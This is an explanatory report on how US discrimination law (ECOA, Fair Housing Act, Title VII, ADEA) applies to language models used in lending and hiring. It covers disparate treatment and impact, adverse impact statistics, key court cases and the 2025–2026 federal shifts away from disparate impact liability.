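# Discrimination law and language models in lending and hiring: rules, audits and proof

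## What do the rules forbid, and where do language models come in?

Discrimination law limits the grounds on which a lender may refuse a loan or an employer may reject a candidate. Congress passed the main US statutes between 1964 and 1990, with loan officers and personnel departments in mind. Banks and employers now also use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt (the instructions and case material a user supplies). A model may read a bank statement, summarize a loan file, rank résumés or answer a customer, and its output may be a decision or a score written as text.

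The old statutes contain no general exception for software. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (April 2024), which other federal agencies joined, took the position that existing law covers automated systems just as it covers other practices. That was the Biden administration's view. Enforcement priorities have since shifted, but the statutes remain in force.

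### Who has protection, and in which decisions

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids using as a basis for a decision. Each statute has its own list. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), in the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) subchapter, covers "any aspect of a credit transaction". Its list includes income from public assistance and an applicant's good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act, whose lending section, the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), also protects disabled people and families with children.

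The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the three main statutes on job discrimination. The EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964) and *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967* (1967) set out two of them. The EEOC's fact sheet *Employment Tests and Selection Procedures* explains how the third, the Americans with Disabilities Act, applies to hiring tests.

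| Statute | Decisions it covers | Protected characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), 1974 | Any aspect of a credit transaction, including business loans | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public-assistance income, use of consumer credit rights |
| Fair Housing Act, 1968 | Home loans and their terms; also sales, rentals, brokerage and appraisals | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, familial status |
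| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Hiring, firing, pay, promotion and other terms of employment | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), 1967 | Hiring, firing, pay and terms; referrals by employment agencies | Age, from 40 up |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), 1990 | Hiring, employment tests, medical questions and examinations, reasonable accommodation | Disability |

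### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a 2009 manual for bank examiners, gives the example of a lender that offered credit cards with a limit of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 to those over 30. That lender wrote its rule down, but more often an examiner has to compare cases. In another of the manual's examples, a lender finds a court judgment in a white couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that the court had vacated it, and makes the loan. But it rejects a minority couple with adverse information in their report without discussing it with them. If the lender has no credible explanation for the difference, that is enough to show disparate treatment, without proof of prejudice or a conscious wish to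 discriminate. In hiring, the EEOC gives the example of an employer who gives a physical agility test only to applicants over 50 because the employer believes they are less able to do the job.

Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The examiners' manual describes a lender that for ten years made no loans below $60,000 on single-family houses. The rule doesn't refer to race, but it excludes minority applicants at a higher rate because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. The standard hiring example in the EEOC's fact sheet is a strength test at Dial, a manufacturer. Women made up 46% of new hires for entry-level production jobs before the test and 15% afterwards. Dial defended the test by citing a fall in injuries, but the EEOC's experts showed that the test was considerably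 harder than the job and that injuries had fallen two years before the test began. A federal appeals court upheld the finding against the company.

The Dial case, like most disparate impact cases, depended on whether the employer could justify its practice. A disparity alone does not break the law, because a firm can defend a practice that serves a real business need, unless another practice would serve that need with less harm. The next section sets out the steps. The Supreme Court accepted the disparate impact theory for employment in 1971, in a case about a high-school diploma requirement, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, as Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC’s disparate impact standards are unconstitutional* recounts.

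In credit, the disparate impact theory now has weaker support than the 2009 manual suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) followed in August, according to Bank Director's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*. A 2026 change to Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, goes further. A later section covers what remains of the theory.

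The same software can produce both kinds of discrimination. If a model scores an applicant lower because of the race their name suggests, the case resembles disparate treatment. The name is a proxy, information that stands in for a protected characteristic. If the model marks down everyone with a long employment gap, the case resembles disparate impact. The lawyer Robert Hinckley points out in Buchalter's *Robert B. Hinckley, Jr. Quoted in American Banker* (2026) that such a rule can screen out people who had cancer or stopped work to care for a relative.

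### How a model turns an application into a recommendation

A conventional credit score starts from a closed list of inputs. The developer chooses the variables, such as payment history and outstanding debt, estimates a weight for each from the records of past borrowers, and applies the same arithmetic to everyone:

$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Newer scoring models combine inputs in more complex ways than adding up points, but they still use a fixed list of inputs, and the same inputs give the same score until the developer changes the model. The ECOA has a provision for such systems, which lets a lender consider age in an "empirically derived credit system" that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", provided that an elderly applicant's age never counts against them. These terms describe a scorecard fitted to repayment records much better than they describe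 a general-purpose language model with a prompt.

A language model splits all the text in its prompt into tokens (words and pieces of words). It computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next, converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates a recommendation to approve or deny the same way it generates any other sentence.

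Two Bank of England researchers, writing in a personal capacity, show the mechanism in a stripped-down form. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote prompts that each describe a fictional mortgage applicant by name, credit score, income, location, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio. They then blocked every possible next token except A, for approval, and B, for denial. If A has the higher logit, the applicant gets the loan. The difference between the two logits,

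$$M = \text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B,$$

measures how firmly the model leans towards approval. Tripathy and Buckmann always took the larger logit, so chance plays no part in their decisions. Many products instead draw the next token at random according to its probability. With only two permitted answers, the chance of approval is then

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M/T}},$$

where T, the "temperature", is a setting that controls how much randomness the user allows. At a temperature of 1, an application with M = 4 fails about twice in a hundred runs. One with M = 0.4 fails about forty times in a hundred, on identical facts. The borderline applicant carries nearly all of the risk. The examiners' manual makes a similar observation about human lenders: disparate treatment is likelier among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, since discretion has more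 room there.

Language models' mistakes can be consistent rather than random, though. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, gave seven language models questions about synthetic mortgage files and ran each model three times. Overall scores ranged only from 80.0 to 82.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 30.9 to 43.2 for the much smaller Mistral Small 24B. They also asked each question about two different sets of documents that called for the same answer. When Gemini got one version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the other wrong as when it got the first right. Most of its mistakes were therefore consistent misreadings. This matters for discrimination law because a consistent misreading works like an unwritten policy that the lender applies to every file.

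A language model is also harder to assess than a credit score because its inputs are not limited to a fixed list of variables. A scorecard with no variable for the applicant's name cannot react to the name, but a prompt that contains a whole application includes the name, the address and the applicant's writing style. A bank statement adds the names of relatives and employers who sent money. Removing the name from the top of the form leaves most of this information in the prompt.

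The other is change over time. The vendor that supplies the tool may replace the underlying model while the product's name and the lender's prompt stay the same. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but a lender that doesn't do this may get different recommendations on the same file from one month to the next. A fairness test is valid only for the combination of model version, prompt and settings that the tester used.

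### Where the output can affect a person

Later steps in lending depend on reading documents correctly. Mortgage underwriters check what applicants claim against their bank statements, which follow no standard format. Toles and colleagues tested models on questions from users of a live loan-assistant chatbot, such as whether payroll deposits match the stated employers or which deposits count as large. The best model scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. Errors in Gemini's lists of transactions included recording a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase and assuming that every wire transfer is international. If a model misses a payroll deposit, the applicant's income looks lower than it is, and even a conventional credit score will then be based on the wrong figure.

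Summaries have a similar effect when they leave facts out. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* describes lenders using generative AI (AI that creates text or other content, language models included) to write short credit memos from submitted documents, financial statements and outside news. A person still makes the decision, but bases it on the memo. If the memo for the couple with the vacated judgment mentioned the judgment but not that a court had vacated it, they could lose the loan, and the loan officer would have no reason to ask about it.

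Recommending approval or a price is the use closest to the decision itself, and academic tests usually simulate it. Tripathy and Buckmann say that language models are not yet standard as standalone credit-risk models, and that they typically predict less well than established methods on structured tables of data. Because their advantage is with text, researchers have proposed hybrids in which a language model extracts facts or signals from documents and a conventional model computes the risk. Any bias in the extraction can pass into the score.

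In hiring, the typical product compares a job posting with each applicant's credentials and puts the strongest matches at the top of the employer's list, as Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* explains. Some tools also adjust to the employer's past choices. Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, is the defendant in a lawsuit that a later section covers. It says in CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* that its tools make no hiring decisions and consider only qualifications, never protected traits. Neither claim rules out discrimination. If a recruiter receives 400 applications and reads only the top 30, the ranking determines the other 370 rejections. Qualifications can also be proxies for protected traits. The same article imagines a company whose executives all went to Ivy League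 colleges and played lacrosse, and whose software learns to look for applicants with similar backgrounds.

Under the ECOA, a lender may not give people different information, or discourage them from applying, on a prohibited basis. Violations in customer service are easy to overlook because they produce no refusal letter. A chatbot that explains to one customer how to correct a credit report, but tells another only that the report is poor, treats them unequally in the same way as the lender in the manual's story of the two couples.

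### What lenders and employers have actually deployed

Most of the large figures in surveys of AI in banking count something other than language models in credit decisions. In May 2025 ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2025) reported that a majority of banks worldwide had deployed generative AI or were deploying it. Banking Exchange's *Most Financial Institutions Using Generative AI* breaks down what appears to be the same survey, which Hanover Research conducted among more than 400 banks for the software vendor Temenos. It reports that 11% had implemented generative AI and 43% were in the process. Celent, a research firm, likewise found two-thirds of 106 US consumer lenders "in production or development", a figure that combines systems in use with systems still being built.

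Lenders' use of generative AI varies by task. In McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, 24% of institutions had fully deployed it for "ad hoc" jobs such as converting documents and answering quick questions. None had fully deployed it to synthesise information for credit decisions, although 27% were piloting this. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, similarly found limited use, mostly to raise staff productivity. One regional institution was piloting a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal policy, and one large institution was testing tools that summarise customer interactions. Firms told the GAO that they held back where they needed reliability or had to explain a result. The GAO interviewed only four deposit-taking institutions, so its account is illustrative,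 and it dates from May 2025.

Evidence from later in 2025 and from 2026 points to wider use, with lending decisions still behind other tasks.

- In October 2025 Ivey (2025), in *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption*, described AI as the norm among mortgage lenders, many of whom nonetheless hesitated to rely on it for originating loans.
- ProSight Financial Association's *AI in Risk Management* reports that 54% of respondents to its 2026 survey of banks' chief risk officers had AI in production. The successes it names are financial-crime monitoring, report writing, quality assurance and early warning of risks.
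- Every community bank in Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* for 2026 used AI in some form, but 30% had only ad hoc tools or features that came inside a vendor's product. Of the banks actively adopting AI, 25% had moved a trial into production.

These last three sources count AI of all kinds, including older machine learning. The best evidence that language models in particular are used in mortgage lending comes from Toles and colleagues, some of whom work at the company Tidalwave and the rest at Columbia University. They report that mortgage firms have begun to build language models into their workflows. Their questions came from a working product, so at least some loan officers already consult a model about applicants' documents, but nobody has published how many. By July 2026, the practice had spread enough for the mortgage financier Fannie Mae to send its *Governance framework on use of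 artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) to lenders on apartment buildings. The framework describes AI models as increasingly embedded in critical processes.

Employers seem to have adopted AI faster than lenders, though the figures are less precise. DeRose (2026), in *Workday’s AI lawsuit keeps spotlight on AI-powered recruiting*, puts the share of companies that use AI in recruiting above 90%, which could include anything from drafting job advertisements to rejecting candidates. American Banker's *Lawsuit calls out AI hiring practices that many banks use* calls AI screening of candidates common among banks and other companies. Scores of US banks, including many of the largest, run Workday's personnel software, according to Crosman (2026), in *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks*. Banks that have the software may not have its screening functions switched on, and none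 of these sources separates language models from older matching algorithms. Still, AI systems that sort people are ordinary products in hiring, while the published evidence suggests that language models that recommend who gets credit are mostly pilots or experiments.

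## How is disparate impact proved?

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. The plaintiff, usually a rejected applicant or an employee, must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that meets the same need with a smaller disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts carried this sequence over to lending, where the lender must give a business justification for its policy. The next section covers whether the sequence still applies under the ECOA.

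The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent at any step. That has been the accepted reading since 1971, though the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected it in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026).

### How the courts and Congress built the three steps

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school education and passing scores on general intelligence tests for its better jobs in North Carolina. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because neither requirement had a significant connection with doing the jobs well. The Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". It accepted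 the census figures as evidence even though they described the state's population, not Duke Power's applicants.

*Griggs* established that a plaintiff could sue over effects and that the employer could answer with a business reason. *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) let the plaintiff respond by pointing to an alternative. The Court reasoned that if another test would serve the employer equally well with a smaller racial effect, the employer may be using its own test as a pretext for discrimination.

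*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate impact cases much harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most employees in other jobs were white. An appeals court thought these percentages were enough to start a case. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued over raw percentages. It required the workers to identify the specific hiring practices behind the imbalance. The employer now only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. If the evidence on both sides was equally good, the workers would lose.

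In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved the burden of proving business necessity to the employer. Plaintiffs must still identify the specific practice they are challenging, but if they show that the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter for a language model that reads an entire application at once.

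Congress was less clear about alternatives. In *Wards Cove* the Court had required an alternative to be equally effective, taking account of its cost and other burdens. The 1991 Act returned the law on alternatives to its state on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. How much this changed is uncertain, because four justices had already proposed the same requirement in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988).

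The Supreme Court extended the theory to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), holding by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it told lower courts to apply a "robust causality requirement", so that defendants do not have to answer for disparities they did not create. A plaintiff must identify the policy that caused a statistical imbalance, not just show that the imbalance exists. The plaintiff in this case, a Dallas non-profit, had alleged that the Texas housing department gave too many tax credits to low-income housing in mostly black inner-city areas and too few to projects in mostly white suburbs. In 2016 the trial court applied the causality requirement and ruled for the department.

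### Measuring the disparity

Suppose a lender approves $x_p$ of $n_p$ applicants from a protected group, and $x_c$ of $n_c$ from a comparison group. The approval rates are $r_p = x_p/n_p$ and $r_c = x_c/n_c$, and the adverse impact ratio is

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{r_p}{r_c}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978.

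The ratio measures the size of a gap, but some gaps are luck. The two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the random variation that would occur if both groups had the same underlying chance of approval:

$$z = \frac{r_c - r_p}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_c}+\frac{1}{n_p}\right)}}, \qquad r = \frac{x_c+x_p}{n_c+n_p}.$$

Here $r$ is the approval rate for both groups together, and the denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. If the groups had equal chances of approval, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. Many statisticians call a result beyond that threshold statistically significant.

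For a lender that approves 600 of 1,000 comparison applicants and 184 of 400 protected ones, the rates are 0.60 and 0.46, so the ratio is 0.46/0.60 = 0.77. The overall approval rate is 784/1,400 = 0.56. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{400}\right)} \approx 0.029,$$

and z is 0.14/0.029, or about 4.8. The table compares this medium-sized lender with a smaller and a larger one. The last column gives the number of extra approvals that would bring the protected group up to the comparison group's rate.

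| Lender | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Ratio | z | Shortfall in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 of 100 (60%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0.75 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Medium | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 184 of 400 (46%) | 0.77 | 4.8 | 56 |
| Large | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 5,700 of 10,000 (57%) | 0.95 | 4.3 | 300 |

The medium lender fails both tests. The small lender has the lowest ratio of the three, but its z is not statistically significant. If its two groups had equal chances of approval, a gap at least that large would appear in about one set of applications in nine. Two more approvals in the protected group would raise its ratio to 0.83. The large lender easily passes the four-fifths rule, but a gap as large as its own would very rarely arise by chance.

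The two measures conflict because only z depends on the number of applicants. If both groups grow tenfold and the approval rates stay the same, the ratio does not change, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ and z grows by the same factor. The small lender's z would exceed 1.96 with about 50% more applicants. Almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough applicants, even one too small to matter, and almost none does with very few.

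Under the 1978 Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. An agency applying the Guidelines to employers with the same figures as the three lenders would probably pursue the medium one, hesitate over the small one, and ask whether three percentage points matter in practice at the large one.

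Courts have put more weight on statistical significance than on the four-fifths rule. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) calls the rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States, but this overstates its authority. In *Watson*, the four justices described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts and declined to set a fixed formula. Judges often start instead from *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a teacher-hiring case in which the Supreme Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect. A z of 1.6 falls below that threshold, while values of 4.3 and 4.8 exceed it.

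A federal appeals court considered a case like the large lender's in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs, and more than 98% of black officers and more than 99% of white officers passed. The ratio of pass rates was about 0.99. The court held that a statistically significant difference was enough for the plaintiffs' opening showing, and that they did not also have to prove it was large. The failure rates were about 1.3% for black officers and 0.3% for white officers, a ratio of more than four. The four-fifths rule detects very little when nearly everyone passes a test or when a lender approves nearly everyone.

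Neither measure works directly for interest rates or credit scores, which have averages instead of approval rates. For those, analysts use the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{y}_p - \bar{y}_c}{s},$$

where $\bar{y}_p$ and $\bar{y}_c$ are the two groups' average prices or scores and $s$ is the standard deviation, the typical spread among individuals. If protected borrowers pay 7.4% on average, comparison borrowers 7.0%, and the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, the difference is 0.25. A positive number is bad for the protected group if $y$ is a price, and good if $y$ is a credit score. By a convention from psychology, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but no statute sets a limit. Like the adverse impact ratio, this measure does not depend on the number of applicants, so it also needs a significance test beside it.

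### Tying the disparity to a practice

A plaintiff with a ratio of 0.77 and a z of 4.8 has shown a disparity, but still has to show which practice caused it. Suppose the medium lender uses a language model to screen applications, and loan officers decide on the ones that pass. The model passes 700 of the 1,000 comparison applicants and 276 of the 400 protected ones. The officers then approve 600 of the 700 and 184 of the 276.

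The pass rates at the screening stage are 70% and 69%, a ratio of 0.99. The approval rates at the officers' stage are 86% and 67%, a ratio of 0.78, with a z of about 6.7. The overall ratio of 0.77 is the product of the two. A plaintiff who blamed the model's screening would have picked the wrong practice, unless the officers got their doubts from something the model wrote. The plaintiff needs the lender's records from each stage to find that out.

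Analyzing each stage separately still does not explain why a practice treats groups differently. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) argue that the four-fifths rule shows a disparity in résumé screening but not its source. They divide the effect of race or sex on a résumé's score into several paths, including one through education and work experience, which they associate with business necessity, and one through names and addresses, which act as proxies.

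This is useful for investigators, but it doesn't fully match the legal categories. A gap that comes from education still counts as a disparity, and the employer still has to justify the education requirement. Duke Power lost its case over such a requirement. Yu and colleagues describe their sorting of variables as one plausible choice among others.

### The Justice Department's narrower reading

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued in a June 2026 opinion for the EEOC that disparate impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. In its view, nearly every job requirement has some disparate impact on some group, so an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to watch its racial totals and adjust them. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters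 because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for thinking it would lose such a suit.

To avoid this conflict, the Office of Legal Counsel would allow liability only where a practice reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It took the idea partly from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights. Each step then becomes harder for the plaintiff:

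- The plaintiff must make a plausible factual case for causation in the first court filing, usually before seeing any of the employer's data.
- The employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements count as job-related from the start.
- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would be equally effective. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

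The concern about quotas is serious, and the Supreme Court expressed it in both *Wards Cove* and *Inclusive Communities*. But the proposed solution is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement and said that a lack of discriminatory intent did not make it lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Duke Power probably did mean to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be true, but the Court did not base its decision on it. Under the narrower reading, Dial might well have been allowed to keep the strength test described in the previous section, because such a test is plausibly connected to physical work even if it is harder than the job.

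The opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), though the firm expects defendants to use the department's arguments. If the Supreme Court accepts those arguments, much of the framework above will change.

### Why age claims differ

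The Office of Legal Counsel left age discrimination out of its opinion because the Constitution gives age less protection than race. The ADEA already has a more lenient standard for employers. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers in Mississippi challenged a pay plan that gave proportionally larger raises to officers with less than five years' service, who tended to be younger. The Supreme Court held that the ADEA allows disparate impact claims, but the officers lost because the city's goal of matching junior salaries at nearby police forces was a reasonable factor other than age.

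In age claims, the "reasonable factor other than age" defence replaces business necessity. The employer must show only that the practice was reasonable, not that it was necessary, and it can win even if the plaintiff identifies an equally good alternative that would harm fewer older workers. The 1991 Act's changes to Title VII's disparate impact rules do not apply to age claims, so the plaintiff must still identify a specific practice, as *Wards Cove* requires. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the employer must prove that its factor was reasonable. The EEOC issued a rule on the defence in 2012.

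### Are the Uniform Guidelines still in force?

The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Labor Department and the Justice Department jointly published the 1978 Guidelines in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Besides the four-fifths rule, the Guidelines contain record-keeping duties and detailed standards for validation, which means showing that a test measures or predicts job performance. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact is discriminating unless it has validated the procedure.

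The Guidelines never had the same force as Title VII. The statute lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan. On everything else, the Guidelines are the agencies' interpretation, which courts need not follow. This is one reason the judges in the Boston case could set the four-fifths rule aside.

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the validation requirements are unlawful, while noting that the Guidelines were "still in effect". Repeal has since begun, but in pieces:

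- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations with an interim rule. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related. The rule took effect on 31 July 2026 and has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
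- The EEOC put repeal on its agenda for the coming year. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes that agenda as a statement of the agency's intent. The EEOC has sent a proposed repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.
- The Labor Department has its own copy, which was still in the federal code in mid-June, in the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The EEOC cannot repeal another agency's copy.

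In June 2026, White House reviewers extended their approval of the Guidelines' data collection, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). Private employers therefore still have to keep the figures used to calculate an adverse impact ratio, even as the EEOC prepares to withdraw its guidance on what the ratio means. If the Guidelines are repealed, plaintiffs could still use those figures in court, because their claims rest on Title VII and the cases since *Griggs*.

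## Which claims can still be brought against US lenders?

Title VII expressly allows disparate impact claims, but the ECOA has no such clause. For nearly fifty years, federal regulators based these claims on a sentence in Regulation B stating that Congress intended an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact in credit law. On 21 July 2026, a sentence with the opposite meaning replaced it. A borrower now has a secure federal disparate impact claim only if the loan concerns a home. For car loans, credit cards and business loans, the claim depends on whether courts agree with the government's new reading of the ECOA.

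### The executive order and the new rule

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they include such liability. The order's main objection is that the threat of lawsuits pushes businesses to decide by race, which the Office of Legal Counsel later argued about Title VII. A president can direct agencies in this way but cannot repeal a statute or stop a borrower from suing.

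The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, then applied the order to credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April, states that the ECOA does not provide for an effects test. Neutral criteria are still unlawful only if they serve as proxies for protected traits, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which a later section covers. It does not change the list of protected characteristics or the lender's duty to notify rejected applicants, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that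 opposes the rule.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which the ECOA permits for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. A bank could previously limit such a program to groups such as women or black business owners. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a criterion, so one whose model treats a national-origin group badly cannot compensate with a loan program for that group. For other traits, such as age, for-profit lenders need evidence that the trait would keep each participant from getting credit without the program. The NCLC expects these conditions to end for-profit programs in practice. In August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to create special purpose credit programs, according to NCUA's *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission* (2026).

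### What does "on the basis of" mean?

The ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and most of the other traits it lists. The CFPB compares this wording with that of the statutes discussed in *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's state of mind, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII and the ADEA qualify because they forbid employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act because it forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The ECOA has no such phrase, and the CFPB concludes that "on the basis of" does not refer to effects.

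The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a June opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, reaches the same result from the ordinary meaning of the words. A lender discriminates against someone "on the basis of" a trait when it treats that trait as a reason for its decision. It would be odd to say that a lender did this by accident, without knowing that the applicant had the trait.

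The weak point in this argument is section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Like the ECOA, it forbids lenders to "discriminate" and does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation, and that section 805 is closely connected to wording elsewhere in the Act that does refer to effects. Section 805 also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination.

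The ECOA's exemptions are different, because a law against intentional discrimination alone would still need them. They let a lender ask about marital status for certain purposes, for instance, or use age in a sound scoring system. The difference is real but small. The CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it wrote section 805, so the exemption is poor evidence of what the original words meant.

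Opponents of the rule also argue from the text. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the ECOA, to describe practices that discriminate through their effects. But the statute in *Griggs* used the words "because of", and the CFPB observes that the Court used the two phrases interchangeably. The choice of phrase therefore probably doesn't settle whether the ECOA covers such practices.

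Opponents find more support in the history of the ECOA. When Congress added race to the statute in 1976, the Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. It named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides, especially on the burden of proof. The Federal Reserve, which was responsible for Regulation B at the time, adopted the effects test in 1977. Eight federal bodies endorsed disparate impact claims under the ECOA in 1994. Bills to limit the statute to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

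The Justice Department answers that the basic ban dates from 1974, so the committee was only giving a later opinion on existing wording. That is a fair point about sex and marital status, which were in the 1974 Act. It is less convincing about race, because the committee was explaining the bill that added race to the statute. The CFPB itself says that Congress re-enacted the whole ECOA in 1976.

In fifty years, the appeals courts have said very little about whether the ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB counts two courts that accepted such claims and two that assumed they were allowed without deciding. The Justice Department counts only one reasoned statement, from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, in *Miller v. American Express* (1982), and argues that even that case decided a different question. None of these courts closely analysed the statute's wording,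 to which the Supreme Court now gives the most weight.

### Why an agency can't settle the question

Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Under that doctrine, known as *Chevron* deference, the Justice Department informally advised the CFPB in 2018 that the bureau could reasonably read the ECOA to cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that a statute has a single best meaning and that judges must find it for themselves.

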